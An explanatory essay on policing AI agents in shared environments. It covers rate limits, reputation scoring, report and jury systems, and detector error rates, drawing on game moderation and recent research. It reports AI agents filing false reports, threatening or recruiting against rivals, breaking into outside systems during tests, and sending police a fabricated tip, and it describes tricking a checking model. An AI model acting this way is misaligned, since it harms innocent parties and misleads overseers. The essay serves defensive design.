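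On a server that can handle 500 requests a second, a limit of ten a second per agent would let one deployer with 200 agents send 2,000 and bring the server down. If the limit applied to each deployer instead, 40 deployers using their full allowance would send only 400 a second. The operator can set the limit by dividing the server's capacity by the largest number of deployers it expects at one time, then reducing the result to leave some spare capacity. When demand is low, it can let deployers use capacity that others leave idle.

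Deployers with a good reason should be able to ask for a higher limit, as the teacher in Second Life might have done. The server should also tell an agent when it has reached its limit and how long to wait. Otherwise the agent may keep trying, as Anthropic's agents did when they jammed their queue.

### Separate zones

An operator who follows Ultima Online's example should start every new agent in the safe zone and, if there is demand for a dangerous zone, admit only agents whose deployers ask for it. Second Life offered similar protection on private islands, whose owners could decide whom to let in. Most attacks took place on the open mainland, according to LinuxInsider's *Griefer Madness*. The islands' control over access is a likely reason, but griefers may also have preferred crowded areas.

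Zones are useful even where nobody wants danger. For example, an encyclopedia could let new agents edit only drafts and have a volunteer or a trusted agent move the good ones into the published articles. If agents made thousands of bad edits, as on DseWiki, readers would never see them and a rollback would affect only drafts.

The borders between zones matter most when something starts to spread. If one agent's message leads other agents to pass it on, the number of copies can double as GriefSpawn did. A limit that counts all copies of a message together, wherever they appear, would slow the spread without leaving the gap that Second Life's residents noticed at the edge of each region. The operator should also be able to close the borders completely for an hour while someone investigates.

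## Keeping reputation scores that are hard to game

A reputation score is a number, computed from a participant's past conduct, that an operator uses to decide what the participant may do or how much to trust what it says. Scores let the operator give reliable agents more freedom instead of having to hold every agent to limits that suit the worst of them, but they also give every deployer a reason to manipulate the scores.

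### Ultima Online's notoriety and murder counts

Ultima Online's militias often couldn't identify offenders, so Origin had the server track them through notoriety, which rated each character on a single scale. Koster admitted in 1998 that this scale identified criminals poorly because it combined different types of behaviour. On any such scale, a killer can offset murders with unrelated good deeds.

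Origin replaced notoriety with several narrower measures. According to Stratics' *Reputation FAQ*, high skills and quests raised a character's fame, while generosity or theft changed its karma, and both scores affected only how computer-controlled characters reacted. Coloured flags showed players whom they could attack: blue for innocent, grey for criminal and red for murderer. Koster wanted the red flag to measure one kind of attack accurately, and accepted that it would miss others.

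When a character died, its player could report everyone who had damaged it, and each report added one to the attacker's murder count. Five reports turned a character red. The count fell by one for every eight hours of play, so killers left their characters logged in and unattended until it ran down, according to Altered Gamer. Others deliberately walked into somebody's area spell so that the server would flag the caster grey, as a criminal, and they could kill him without penalty.

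Origin later added a second count that fell by one only every 40 hours. In *Guide*, a post on a fan server's forum, Derrick quotes an example from a 1999 players' guide. A killer with five murders needs 40 hours to turn blue. If he kills again after each eight-hour wait, every murder adds 40 hours to the time remaining, which he has reduced by only eight. After two more murders, he is 104 hours from turning blue.

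This was an improvement, but an agent that can sit idle around the clock can wait out 104 hours in less than five days, and its deployer can use another account in the meantime. Koster (2006), in *Rep systems*, writes that Origin also tried permanent marks for repeat offenders. He thinks all these versions failed because they recorded only bad conduct, so a player with a bad record could start again with a clean one. A score therefore has to rank a good record above an empty one, so that participants lose something by starting again.

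### The Beta score

A simple formula called the Beta score does this:

score = (*a* + good) ÷ (*a* + *b* + good + bad)

"Good" and "bad" are the numbers of good and bad acts on record. The operator chooses *a* and *b*, which work like good and bad acts that it assumes before it has seen any. If both are 1, an agent with no record scores 0.5. Take two agents that have each behaved well nine times out of ten:

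| | Good acts | Bad acts | Score | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 9 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Veteran | 900 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.88 to 0.92 |

The likely range has a 95% chance of containing the agent's true rate of good conduct, if that rate is stable and each act is independent evidence. For anything risky, the operator should judge the agent by the bottom of the range, because the newcomer could easily misbehave four times in ten.

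Koster complained that users find it hard to compare a rating of five out of five from one person with four out of five from 127 people. The Beta score combines the rating and the number of raters into a single number. If each rating of four counts as 0.8 of a good act and 0.2 of a bad one, the scores are 0.67 and 0.80, so the participant with 127 ratings ranks higher.

A plain average is much easier to manipulate than the Beta score. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines ERC-8004, a public registry on several blockchains where anyone can rate an agent. Its built-in summary averages the ratings, which can be almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. The Beta score counts each rating as at most one bad act, so the same rating would have lowered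 the agent's score by less than a thousandth of a point.

ERC-8004 also records different measures in the same field, repeating the mistake Koster found in notoriety. Under the label "review", some people rated agents out of 5 and others out of 100. Other entries used the field for an agent's revenue in dollars. An operator should keep a separate score, with a fixed scale, for each kind of conduct, such as paying debts or writing accurate articles.

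### Decay and waiting

An agent's conduct last year is weak evidence of what it will do today, so many systems give older acts less weight. Johnson's system for running a knowledge base shrinks an agent's totals for good and bad conduct at the same rate, so an idle agent keeps its score but the score becomes less certain.

Waiting still helps an offender. An agent with 20 good acts and 80 bad ones scores 0.21. At the rate of decay in Johnson's simulation, that record keeps only 1% of its weight after about 460 idle rounds, and ten good acts then raise the score to 0.93.

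*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes a rating service called Cairn, in which a rating loses half its weight every three days. In simulations with agents that gave correct answers at first and then only wrong ones, Cairn detected 95% of these agents, and detected the rest when the simulation ran longer. But other agents then stopped using the offenders, the bad ratings faded, and the offenders got work again until Cairn next detected them.

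The operator can fix this by removing each bad mark only after, say, 50 confirmed good acts, instead of letting it expire with time. Under this rule, Ultima Online's killers could not have cleared their names by standing still. The good acts should involve stakes similar to those of the violation. Otherwise, an agent that stole $1,000 could make up for it with 50 one-cent sales.

### Newcomer tiers and aged accounts

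Johnson's system gives a new agent the smallest possible vote, puts its contributions in a queue for closer checking, and doesn't let it review others' work. Once the agent has been active enough and has a good enough score, it becomes established and may review. The most trusted agents may also challenge entries that reviewers have accepted.

Tiers make old accounts valuable, so attackers have a reason to buy them. ERC-8004 makes this easy because its identities are tokens that an owner can transfer along with their record. An operator can move an account back to the lowest tier when it is sold, but a seller who quietly gives the buyer the secret key will avoid that reset. A deposit that stays in the seller's name is a better safeguard.

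An attacker can also combine low-weight votes from many accounts. If a newcomer's vote counts for 0.05 and a trusted agent's for 1, 200 new accounts have the same voting weight as ten trusted agents. Johnson acknowledges that a patient attacker can wait for the accounts to mature. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the total influence of each person or organisation instead of each account. This again requires the operator to know who the deployers are.

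### Trust networks and mutual praise

EigenTrust, a method that Johnson borrows from file-sharing networks, gives more weight to praise from participants who are themselves trusted:

1. The operator names a few participants that it already trusts.
2. Each participant divides its trust among the others according to how well its dealings with them went. Bad dealings count as zero.
3. A program passes trust along these links over and over, returning a fixed share to the operator's chosen few each time, until the numbers settle.

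A thousand accounts that praise only each other end up with no trust, because none reaches them from outside. But if a trusted agent praises one of them, the ring can multiply the trust it receives. If 15% of all trust returns to the operator's chosen few at each step, a ring that praises only its own members ends up with almost seven times as much trust as it would have by praising outsiders. In Johnson's version, some trust also reaches the ring because an agent with no good dealings yet spreads its trust evenly over everyone.

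Payments are harder to fake than praise. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) rate a seller by following payments outward from the sellers that a particular buyer already uses. They tested this on 66 million agent transactions worth $6.1 million, with simulated attackers trying to mislead 813 buyers. Manipulating the ratings cost 20% of what those buyers had spent, and was about 23 times harder than manipulating the usual method, which recommends whatever similar buyers chose.

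Any network that starts from the user's own contacts is little use to someone who has none. Koster points out that newcomers need a rating system most, since veterans can ask their friends. An operator could share its own list of trusted participants with each newcomer as a starting point and let the newcomer's experience gradually replace it.

### Ratings parties in Second Life

Second Life once let residents rate each other in several categories, and Linden Lab paid a bonus to those with good ratings. Giving a rating cost money, but the bonus was paid repeatedly. According to Engadget's *Peering Inside* (2008), residents soon held ratings parties, where they praised each other to earn extra income. Some volunteers refused to help newcomers who didn't rate them first. Gangs also met to ruin a chosen victim's rating. *Rating system proposal*, by the resident Nekokami Dragonfly (2005), mentions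 complaints about people with ratings for building who had never made even a plywood box.

Linden Lab eventually stopped paying the bonus, but residents kept spending money to improve their ratings. By early 2006 few experienced residents took notice of anyone's rating except their own, and Linden Lab later scrapped the system. The small charge per rating failed to protect the system because the reward was worth more.

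ERC-8004's ratings are far cheaper to fake. Xiong and colleagues found that the typical agent needed only one perfect rating to reach an average of 90, which cost between 0.3 and 5.5 cents depending on the blockchain. They also traced where reviewers first received money. On the blockchain with the most ratings, 90.6% of reviewers belonged to groups with a common source, and removing their ratings left 86.8% of rated agents with none. A common source doesn't prove that one person controlled a group, but the largest groups also moved from agent to agent leaving the same scores and labels, which looks automated.

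At least 98.7% of ERC-8004's ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence that the reviewer had ever dealt with the agent. An operator can do much better by accepting ratings only after a completed transaction that its own server has recorded, and only one rating per deployer for each transaction. Two deployers could still trade with each other to exchange praise, so the operator should give each repeated rating between the same pair less weight.

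The operator can also ask for ratings instead of waiting for them. A commenter on Koster's post describes AmberMUSH, a text world where any player could nominate another for advancement but a secret panel of five randomly chosen players decided, so collecting nominations from friends helped a player very little. The commenter thought this would fail in a large game, where panel members wouldn't know the nominees, but a panel of agents could read a nominee's record in seconds.

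### How much reputation helps

Johnson simulated 100 agents reviewing 1,000 entries proposed for a knowledge base, with five reviewers to an entry. In the moderate version, 40 agents were honest. The others included lazy agents that approved everything, malicious ones, faulty ones, and a few that built up trust and then exploited it. In the stress version, only 25 were honest. The table shows precision, the share of accepted entries that were really good:

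| System | Moderate | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0.509 | 0.430 |
| Majority vote | 0.791 | 0.740 |
| Johnson's full system | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Full system without reputation | 0.794 | 0.738 |
| Full system with visible votes | 0.744 | 0.721 |

Weighting votes by reputation added 3.2 percentage points in the moderate version and 6.9 under stress. Hiding votes until everyone had voted helped more, adding 8.2 and 8.6 points. With visible votes, the elaborate system did worse than a plain majority vote, probably because Johnson had programmed a tenth of the agents to copy the reviewer with the highest reputation.

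Real agents may copy each other more or less than this. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study of debating agents in which a minority that argued confidently led the rest to adopt the attacker's chosen answer. Hiding votes takes little effort, so an operator should do it first, even if the exact benefit is uncertain.

Even with the full system, between one in six and one in five accepted entries fell short of the standard. The system also raised a reviewer's score for agreeing with the weighted majority, so a reviewer who was right when the others were wrong usually lost reputation. Johnson partly corrects this by penalising everyone who approved an entry that later turns out to be bad. An operator could also mix in entries whose quality it already knows and score reviewers on those.

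Johnson then replayed 1,670 decisions from Community Notes, where users of the social network X rate corrections to posts. His system matched the actual outcome in 98.9% of cases, and a majority vote matched it in 99.1%. His system did better on notes with at most 15 ratings (99.5% against 98.0%), but there were only 198 of these, so the difference is three notes. It did worse on notes with more than 200 ratings (95.0% against 98.2%). Reputation seems most useful when few people have voted or many voters are dishonest. An operator with plenty of honest voters may not need it.

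### What the score should control

The more a score allows an agent to do, the more the agent can gain by betraying the people who trust it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either continue working honestly or cheat once, keep the proceeds and start again with a damaged reputation. The agent does better by staying honest only if the earnings it would lose by cheating, plus the cost of starting again, exceed the proceeds.

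Suppose an agent's good record is worth $2,000 in future profit and starting again costs $100. Cheating is unprofitable if the agent's score lets it hold $1,000 of customers' money, but profitable if the score lets it hold $5,000. In the second case, the agent's excellent record made the theft possible. Cally's bank in EVE Online worked the same way. *AgentValve* (2026) makes the related point that customers' possible losses have no upper limit if payments grow with reputation.

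The operator should therefore cap what even the best score can unlock. In the example, the cap would be somewhat below $2,100, and a deposit would allow a higher cap. Gatta and colleagues caution that a deposit also makes honest work more expensive, which can lead an agent to put less effort into that work.

A low score shouldn't cut an agent off completely. Chard and colleagues compared ways for agents to choose partners and measured how well Cairn identified liars under each, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Cairn scored 1.00 when agents chose at random, 0.94 when they favoured partners with high reputation scores but sometimes used others, and 0.07 when they refused everyone below a threshold. In the last case, nobody dealt with the suspects, so no new ratings came in. The threshold may still have protected the agents that used it, but it left an honest agent with an unlucky start no way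 to recover. Small, easily reversible jobs would give such an agent a chance and produce the missing ratings.

Cairn also depended on an honest majority. Agents that gave all their honest peers the lowest rating did almost no damage while they were a minority, but as they approached half of the population, Cairn wrongly flagged nearly every honest agent. If one deployer can add a hundred accounts in an afternoon, the operator should count deployers rather than accounts when determining whether the majority is honest. The operator should also score the reliability of an agent's accusations separately from its work, because an agent can do excellent work and still make unreliable accusations.

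### Account, model or deployer

A deployer can replace an agent's model and keep its account, name and score. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) describes a personal agent that moves to a new server and gets a new model while its user continues to treat it as the same agent. This continuity may suit the user, but 900 good acts by the old model are weak evidence of how the new one will behave.

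Scoring the model instead would give the same score to agents that behave very differently, as the Gemini agents in Emergence World's mixed town did. A serious fault in a model version is a good reason to warn everyone who uses it, but it doesn't show that each of their agents has misbehaved.

Like penalties, reputation scores meant to deter misconduct should attach to the deployer. Gatta and colleagues likewise conclude that reputation disciplines an agent poorly when no lasting, accountable party is responsible for it. But if only the deployer had a score, an untested agent would benefit from the good record of the deployer's older agents, and one faulty agent would damage the reputation of all the others.

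An operator can keep one record for each deployer and another for each agent. The deployer's record would set deposits, spending caps and the number of agents allowed. The agent's record would cover the quality of its work, and the operator would discount it whenever the deployer changed the model or rewrote the instructions. If the veteran with 900 good acts and 100 bad ones kept a tenth of its record after such a change, its score would fall only from 0.90 to 0.89, but the likely range would widen from about 4 percentage points to about 12. The agent would then have to earn back the riskier permissions.

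Deployers will hide changes to an agent if reporting them hurts its reputation too much, so the operator should offer a quick way to restore the record. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes testing an agent before and after a change and comparing its decisions with known correct answers, without relying on the agent's account of itself. An agent that decides the same way on a few dozen such tasks could keep most of its record. The operator could also repeat the tasks occasionally, without notice, to catch changes that the deployer didn't report or know about.

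### Sharing records between platforms

A griefer banned from one game can move to another whose operator knows nothing about him. In The Escapist in November 2007, Allen Varney proposed addressing this with a "Griefer Standard", a common data format for game companies to exchange profiles of griefers, so that players' complaints would work like criminal records. He later imagined volunteers circulating lists of offenders with the type and severity of each violation, though he expected this to fail in all but the most popular worlds.

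ERC-8004 now offers agents something similar. By May 2026 it held more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 ratings across three blockchains, and any service can read them. Xiong and colleagues compared agents registered on more than one blockchain and found no significant correlation between their scores on each. Because so many of the ratings are doubtful, this doesn't show that honest records would fail to carry over, but nobody should rely on the current scores yet.

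Sharing also spreads mistakes. Suppose ten platforms each wrongly ban 1% of honest agents, independently of one another. If every platform also bans any agent that another has banned, 9.6% of honest agents lose access to all ten. If each platform instead waits until two others have independently banned an agent, the figure falls to about 0.4%, but an offender banned from only one platform can still use the other nine. The second rule also stops working if platforms base their bans on each other's lists, because one mistake then looks like several confirmations.

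Some mistakes are also hard to take back. A reviewer can revoke a rating on ERC-8004, but the registry marks it as revoked rather than deleting it, so a service that doesn't check for the mark may still count it. Cairn's three-day half-life, by contrast, makes accusations fade quickly, whether they are true or false. Cairn also makes warnings hard to find, so an agent that finds none can't assume that none exist. When Chard and colleagues searched it by task, the right tool or data source appeared in the first five results only 34% of the time if most of its ratings were bad, compared with 72% otherwise.

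Platforms also forbid different things. Stealing a bank's deposits is allowed in EVE Online but would be a crime in a real market, so a single shared score would bring back the problem with notoriety. Platforms should instead share records of individual violations they have confirmed, each listing the rule broken, the evidence, the date and the deployer responsible. Each platform could then ignore records of conduct it allows and calculate its own score from the rest. The platform that issued a record should have to correct it everywhere if an appeal succeeds, and every record should expire unless that platform renews it.

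Such sharing reduces privacy. If a deployer uses a different certified pseudonym on each platform, a bad record on one can't follow them to another, but linking the pseudonyms would remove most of the privacy they provide. For a forum or a game, that is probably too much to give up to catch a few more griefers. Markets that handle other people's money have a stronger case for linking them, and would normally know who their deployers are anyway.

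## Handling reports and confirming violations

Operators learn of most violations from participants' reports or from software that searches the logs, and both sometimes flag an agent that broke no rule. Operators therefore need a way to confirm a violation before they act on it or report it to other platforms. The operators of two very popular online games gave this job to their players, and both came to rely more on software.

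### The League of Legends Tribunal

In League of Legends, two teams fight each other, and a player who abuses others or loses on purpose can ruin the match for everyone else. Riot Games, which runs the game, opened the Tribunal in 2011 to let players judge such cases. *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games* (2015) explains that a player faced the Tribunal only after receiving more than a few hundred reports. The Tribunal then built a case from up to five of the reported matches. Jurors saw the chat logs, the scores and the reporters' comments, but not the players' names. Between 100 and 150 jurors voted, and the majority decided.

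Riot tried to keep out careless jurors. At launch, only players at level 30 with no bans could serve, according to PC Gamer's *Using League of Legends' new peer review system to judge griefers*. Jurors had to look at a case for at least a minute before voting and could judge only three cases a day. Even at one minute per juror, a verdict took about two hours of volunteers' time.

MMOHuts' *League of Legends introduces the Tribunal* reported that jurors who voted with the majority earned some of the game's currency. This incentive was risky because fewer than 10% of cases ended in a pardon, by one player's count in KitGuru's *Less than 10 per cent of LoL tribunal cases end in pardon*. A juror who voted to punish everybody would have earned the reward more than nine times in ten without reading anything. If an operator rewards AI agents for reviewing reports, some will probably also learn to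 vote for punishment without reading them, unless the reward depends on test cases with known answers.

The high rate of punishment doesn't show whether the jurors were careless or accurate. Most players with several hundred reports against them had probably done something wrong, so careful jurors would also have punished most of them. Jeffrey Lin, who led Riot's work on player behaviour, admitted that some well-behaved players received warnings or temporary bans that they didn't deserve. He added that Riot had not seen any of them punished often enough to lose a *League of Legends* account permanently (Khaw, 2013). Lin sensibly thought players should be asking what error rate was acceptable, but an operator can't work out its error rate from verdicts alone, because they record only what the jurors thought.

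Riot took the Tribunal down in early 2014 for what it said was an upgrade, according to Kotaku Australia. Years later, Riot's Ben Forbes told players it probably wasn't coming back, because it was slow, inefficient and sometimes "wildly inaccurate". *League of Legends’ Tribunal “Probably Isn’t Coming Back” Anytime Soon* also quotes him as crediting the Tribunal with helping Riot build its software for detecting abusive chat. By then Riot had roughly 100 million votes for the software to learn from, according to SiliconANGLE's *How League of Legends fights player abuse with machine learning* (2015).

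Blackburn and Kwak (2014), in *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games*, tested this idea on more than 10 million reports about 1.46 million players. Their program worked well on cases where the jurors overwhelmingly agreed. An operator could leave clear cases to software and give people the cases on which reviewers would disagree.

Chat is also easier to judge than gameplay. Forbes described a teammate who stopped joining fights and told the enemy where his own team was. Riot's support staff had to review that case by hand before they could punish the player.

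### Counter-Strike's Overwatch

The worst offenders in Valve's shooting game Counter-Strike are cheaters, such as players who use software to aim for them. Through a system called Overwatch, Valve let experienced players watch a recording of a suspect's match and decide whether the suspect had cheated. Valve used their verdicts to train a program called VACnet, which then picked out more suspects for Overwatch, as FastML's *How to solve the cheaters problem in Counter-Strike* explains.

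Valve's John McDonald said in a 2018 talk that cases from players' reports ended in a conviction only 15–30% of the time, compared with 80–95% for VACnet's cases (PC Gamer, *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters*).

The software's advantage may be smaller than these figures suggest. Valve trained VACnet on Overwatch verdicts and used it to estimate how likely a juror was to convict. Its high conviction rate shows that it predicted jurors well, but if jurors often mistook very good players for cheats, VACnet would have learned to make the same mistake. The low rate for players may reflect honest mistakes rather than lies, since someone who has just lost to a brilliant shot may sincerely suspect cheating.

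Some reports were dishonest, however. Wozniak's *Cheater Ring in CS:GO Kept Itself Safe for Years While Banning Others* describes how a ring of cheaters used Overwatch to protect its own members and get other players banned. They used bots to file reports, and had already found a way around one of Valve's fixes. WIN.gg's *CSGO devs claim to have fixed a new report botting exploit* says that Valve announced another fix in August 2020, days after a YouTube video exposed the scheme. A deployer with thirty AI agents could easily do the same. Reviewers can reasonably use the number of reports against an agent to decide which case to look at first, but they should never use it to decide guilt.

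### What the two games use now

Riot has extended automatic detection from chat to sabotage. *Riot is quietly rewriting how League handles trolls* describes a detector that looks for patterns such as repeated deliberate deaths or walls that trap a player's own teammates. Riot introduced the detector with a 2025 update, and daily bans rose about tenfold in live tests.

Riot claims that the detector is 99.95% accurate. If this means that 99.95% of bans are correct, one in 2,000 banned players is innocent. But it could also mean that the detector clears 99.95% of innocent players. In that case, if it examined a million players, of whom 1,000 were saboteurs, it would wrongly flag about 500 people. Even if it caught every saboteur, a third of the players it flagged would be innocent.

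Valve publishes no error rate for its cheat detection in Counter-Strike 2. csdb.gg's *How Bad Is the CS2 Cheating Problem?* defends this on the grounds that details about detection help people who write cheats. That is a good reason to keep the method secret, but an error rate alone would help them little. In July 2026 Valve fixed a bug that had let some malicious players avoid VACnet altogether. An operator who only counted bans would not have noticed such a gap, because the count leaves out cheaters the detector never examined.

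### Why most flagged agents may be innocent

To evaluate a detector, the operator needs to know its true positive rate, its false positive rate, and how common violations are. The true positive rate is the share of rule-breaking participants the operator catches, and the false positive rate is the share of rule-abiding participants the operator wrongly accuses.

Suppose 1% of an environment's 10,000 agents break the rules, and a detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 90 of the 100 violators. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 other agents, so only 90 of the 585 flagged agents are guilty. An operator who banned them all would ban more than five innocent agents for every guilty one. For half of the flagged agents to be guilty, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9%.

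A second check on the flagged agents is often easier than building a better detector. The table assumes that every check has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently:

| Checks an agent has failed | Agents | Guilty | Share guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 585 | 90 | 15% |
| Two | 106 | 81 | 77% |
| Three | 74 | 73 | 98% |

Each check also lets some violators go, and 27 of the original 100 escape by the end. The assumption of independence matters even more, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The second check should therefore use different evidence where possible, such as the server's log of what an agent did instead of the messages it wrote.

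Anthropic searched for very rare violations in this way after its Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed these and found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as serious. An operator who punished agents based on the first scan alone would have been wrong nearly every time, but the scan reduced the number of transcripts to review by 98%. Anthropic's earlier search, of only about 141,000 transcripts, had missed one of the four incidents.

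Reports can help in the same way, even if most of them are wrong. If a fifth of reported agents are guilty, which is within the range for cases reported by players in Counter-Strike, then 82% of the reported agents that the detector flags will be guilty, compared with 15% of those it flags when it checks everyone. But this works only if guilty agents are more likely than innocent ones to be reported, and a competitor may have good reason to report an innocent agent.

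### How AI agents used a report button

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested what agents do with a report button when they compete with each other. They built three environments:

| Environment | What each agent did in a round | What it earned |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Wrote a post promoting its product | A point for each of 64 simulated users who liked its post best |
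| Chatbots | Answered the same request as one rival | A point if more of five simulated users preferred its answer |
| Fishery | Took up to 100 fish from a shared lake | A point for each fish |

The rules came from real policies. Advertisers, for example, could not make deceptive claims, and fishers had to fish sustainably. Agents could report each other, and once the operator removed an agent, it earned nothing more. Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds, and the researchers ran every setting with eight random seeds. The first two environments had 16 to 64 agents, and the fishery had 4 to 20.

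The researchers made half of the agents bad, using four methods. They gave one kind of bad agent extra training ("fine-tuning") on bad advice and insecure computer code, unrelated to advertising, chatbots or fish. The other three kinds received instructions, ranging from an order to win at all costs to an explicit order to use reports as a weapon. Combining the three environments with the four kinds of bad agent gave 12 settings.

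At first, the researchers removed every agent that anyone reported. This policy removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the advertising and chatbot environments, the fine-tuned agents filed many false reports against competitors, although nothing in their training had mentioned reporting. Only the bad agents explicitly reasoned that a report could get rid of a rival. A few of them also threatened competitors or tried to recruit others to report someone.

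In the fishery, the same fine-tuned agents' reports were mostly accurate. An advertiser gains when any competitor is removed, honest or not, but a fisher gains most from removing those who are emptying the lake. Ye and Steinhardt take this difference as evidence that the agents were acting strategically. It also suggests that an operator can make reports more honest by ensuring that participants gain little from removing a rival who follows the rules.

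This didn't work on agents ordered to win at all costs. They filed false reports in the fishery too and removed so many agents that the simulation collapsed within three rounds.

In the chatbot environment, the researchers had to remind all agents to consider whether their last opponent had broken a rule, because hardly any filed reports without a reminder. League of Legends players were also slow to report bad behaviour until somebody urged them to. The reminder also told agents to think about how to climb the leaderboard, which may have given some of them the idea of filing false reports. Good agents received the same reminder, so it can't explain why the bad ones lied more, but agents might file fewer false reports without it.

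### Five ways to act on a report

Ye and Steinhardt then compared removal on report with four alternatives:

1. **Remove on report.** Any report removes the accused agent.
2. **Check first.** A small language model compares the agent's actions in the last three rounds with the rules. The operator removes the agent only if the model finds a clear violation.
3. **Punish rejected reporters.** The same check decides, but if it rejects a report, the operator removes the reporter.
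4. **Weigh reporters.** Each agent's reports carry a weight that depends on how many of its earlier reports proved valid. The weights of all reports against an agent add up, and the operator checks the agent once they reach the weight of a single report from a newcomer.
5. **Weigh with escalating penalties.** This works like the fourth method, but each false report lowers the reporter's weight more than the one before.

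To compare them, the researchers plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate as each simulation went on. They divided the area under this curve by the area that random removals would give. A score of 1 is therefore no better than chance, and higher is better. The table gives the scores with fine-tuned bad agents, then each method's range over all 12 settings:

| Method | Advertising | Chatbots | Fishery | Lowest of 12 | Highest of 12 |
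|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Check first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Punish rejected reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Weigh reporters | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| Weigh with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 | 4.47 |

Removal based on a report alone did worse than chance in five of the 12 settings. Checking the report first did better than removal without checking in 11 settings and tied in the other, even though the model doing the checking was tiny by current standards.

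When an operator only checks reports, a dishonest reporter can try again in the next round without penalty. If, for example, the check wrongly confirms 5% of accusations against innocent agents, and these errors are independent, an innocent agent has a 64% chance of removal after 20 false reports. An operator should therefore treat all reports about the same act as one case and reopen it only for new evidence.

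Punishing agents whose reports were rejected scored best in five settings, and in all five the researchers had told or encouraged the bad agents to abuse reporting. These agents filed so many false reports that the rule removed them quickly. But with fine-tuned agents in the chatbot environment, the rule scored 0.72, the worst result of all. It removes an honest agent for one mistaken report, or for a correct report that the small model fails to confirm. Participants who see this happen to others may also stop reporting.

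Escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, and third by a small margin in the other. They never removed reporters, so an agent that made an honest mistake lost only some influence. They also needed less checking than the second method in eight settings, because the operator could ignore reports from agents that had often been wrong. Most operators won't know what kind of bad agents to expect, and Ye and Steinhardt recommend escalating penalties in that case.

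### How fast a reporter loses influence

The weights come from the Beta score, with valid and false reports in place of good and bad acts:

weight = (*a* + valid) ÷ (*a* + *b* + valid + penalty)

Ye and Steinhardt set *a* to 2 and *b* to 1, so a newcomer starts with a weight of 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. The methods differ in how they calculate the penalty. In the symmetric version, each false report counts once. In the asymmetric version, each counts *k* times. In the escalating version, the first counts *k* times, the second 2*k* times, the third 3*k* times, and so on.

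With *k* = 3, a reporter with four valid and four false reports has a symmetric weight of 6 ÷ (7 + 4) = 0.55, hardly less than a newcomer's, and an asymmetric weight of 6 ÷ (7 + 12) = 0.32. Escalation raises the penalty to 3 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 30, which lowers the weight to 6 ÷ (7 + 30) = 0.16. It then takes five such reports against an agent to trigger a check.

| Reporter's record | Symmetric | Asymmetric | Escalating |
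|---|---|---|---|
| No reports | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 valid, 4 false | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 40 valid, 40 false | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| 190 valid, 10 false | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.54 |

The third row shows why escalation helps. An agent that mixes true reports with false ones keeps at least a quarter of full influence under the first two formulas, however many false reports it files. With escalation, its influence keeps shrinking.

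The last row shows a problem that probably would not have appeared within 15 rounds. After 200 reports, a reporter that is right 95% of the time has less influence than a newcomer, and after 1,000 its weight would be only 0.20. The agents that report most would lose their influence, although an operator probably needs them most. Counting only the latest 100 reports would solve this, since the same reporter would keep a weight of about 0.68.

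Unlike the agents in these simulations, a real deployer's agents could get back to 0.67 by opening new accounts. The operator should therefore start each new agent at its deployer's current weight and cap the deployer's total influence.

### How much to rely on these simulations

Half of the agents in every simulation broke the rules. When violators are that common, even a mediocre check is right about most of the agents it flags. If only 1% of agents broke the rules, the same check would accuse far more innocent agents for each guilty one, so the scores in the table probably wouldn't hold. The ranking of the methods is more likely to hold, though nobody has tested it with so few violators.

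The researchers also used a larger language model to decide which agents had actually broken a rule. It agreed with a more expensive model on 81–89% of agents but tended to miss violations, so some reports counted as false may have been true.

The users who voted for posts and answers were language models too, and real customers might reward honest advertisers more or less than these did. Permanent removal was the only penalty. An operator that can issue a warning or a short suspension can act on weaker evidence, because a mistake does less damage.

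Nobody in the simulations attacked the model that did the checking, and this is the most worrying gap. A real agent could write posts that get the model to clear it, or give a reason for its report that gets the model to find somebody else guilty. Operators can reduce this risk by using language models only for checks that need them. For example, the server's records are enough to enforce the building world's rule about plots. A language model would still have to judge whether an advertisement was deceptive, and people should check a random sample of its decisions.

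### The false tip in Philadelphia

An agent can file a false report even when it has no competitor to harm. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had told it to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

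The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the page contained no description of the killer. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anybody. That seems likely, since the model had nothing to gain, but a detective who read the tip would have wasted as much time on it as on a deliberate lie.

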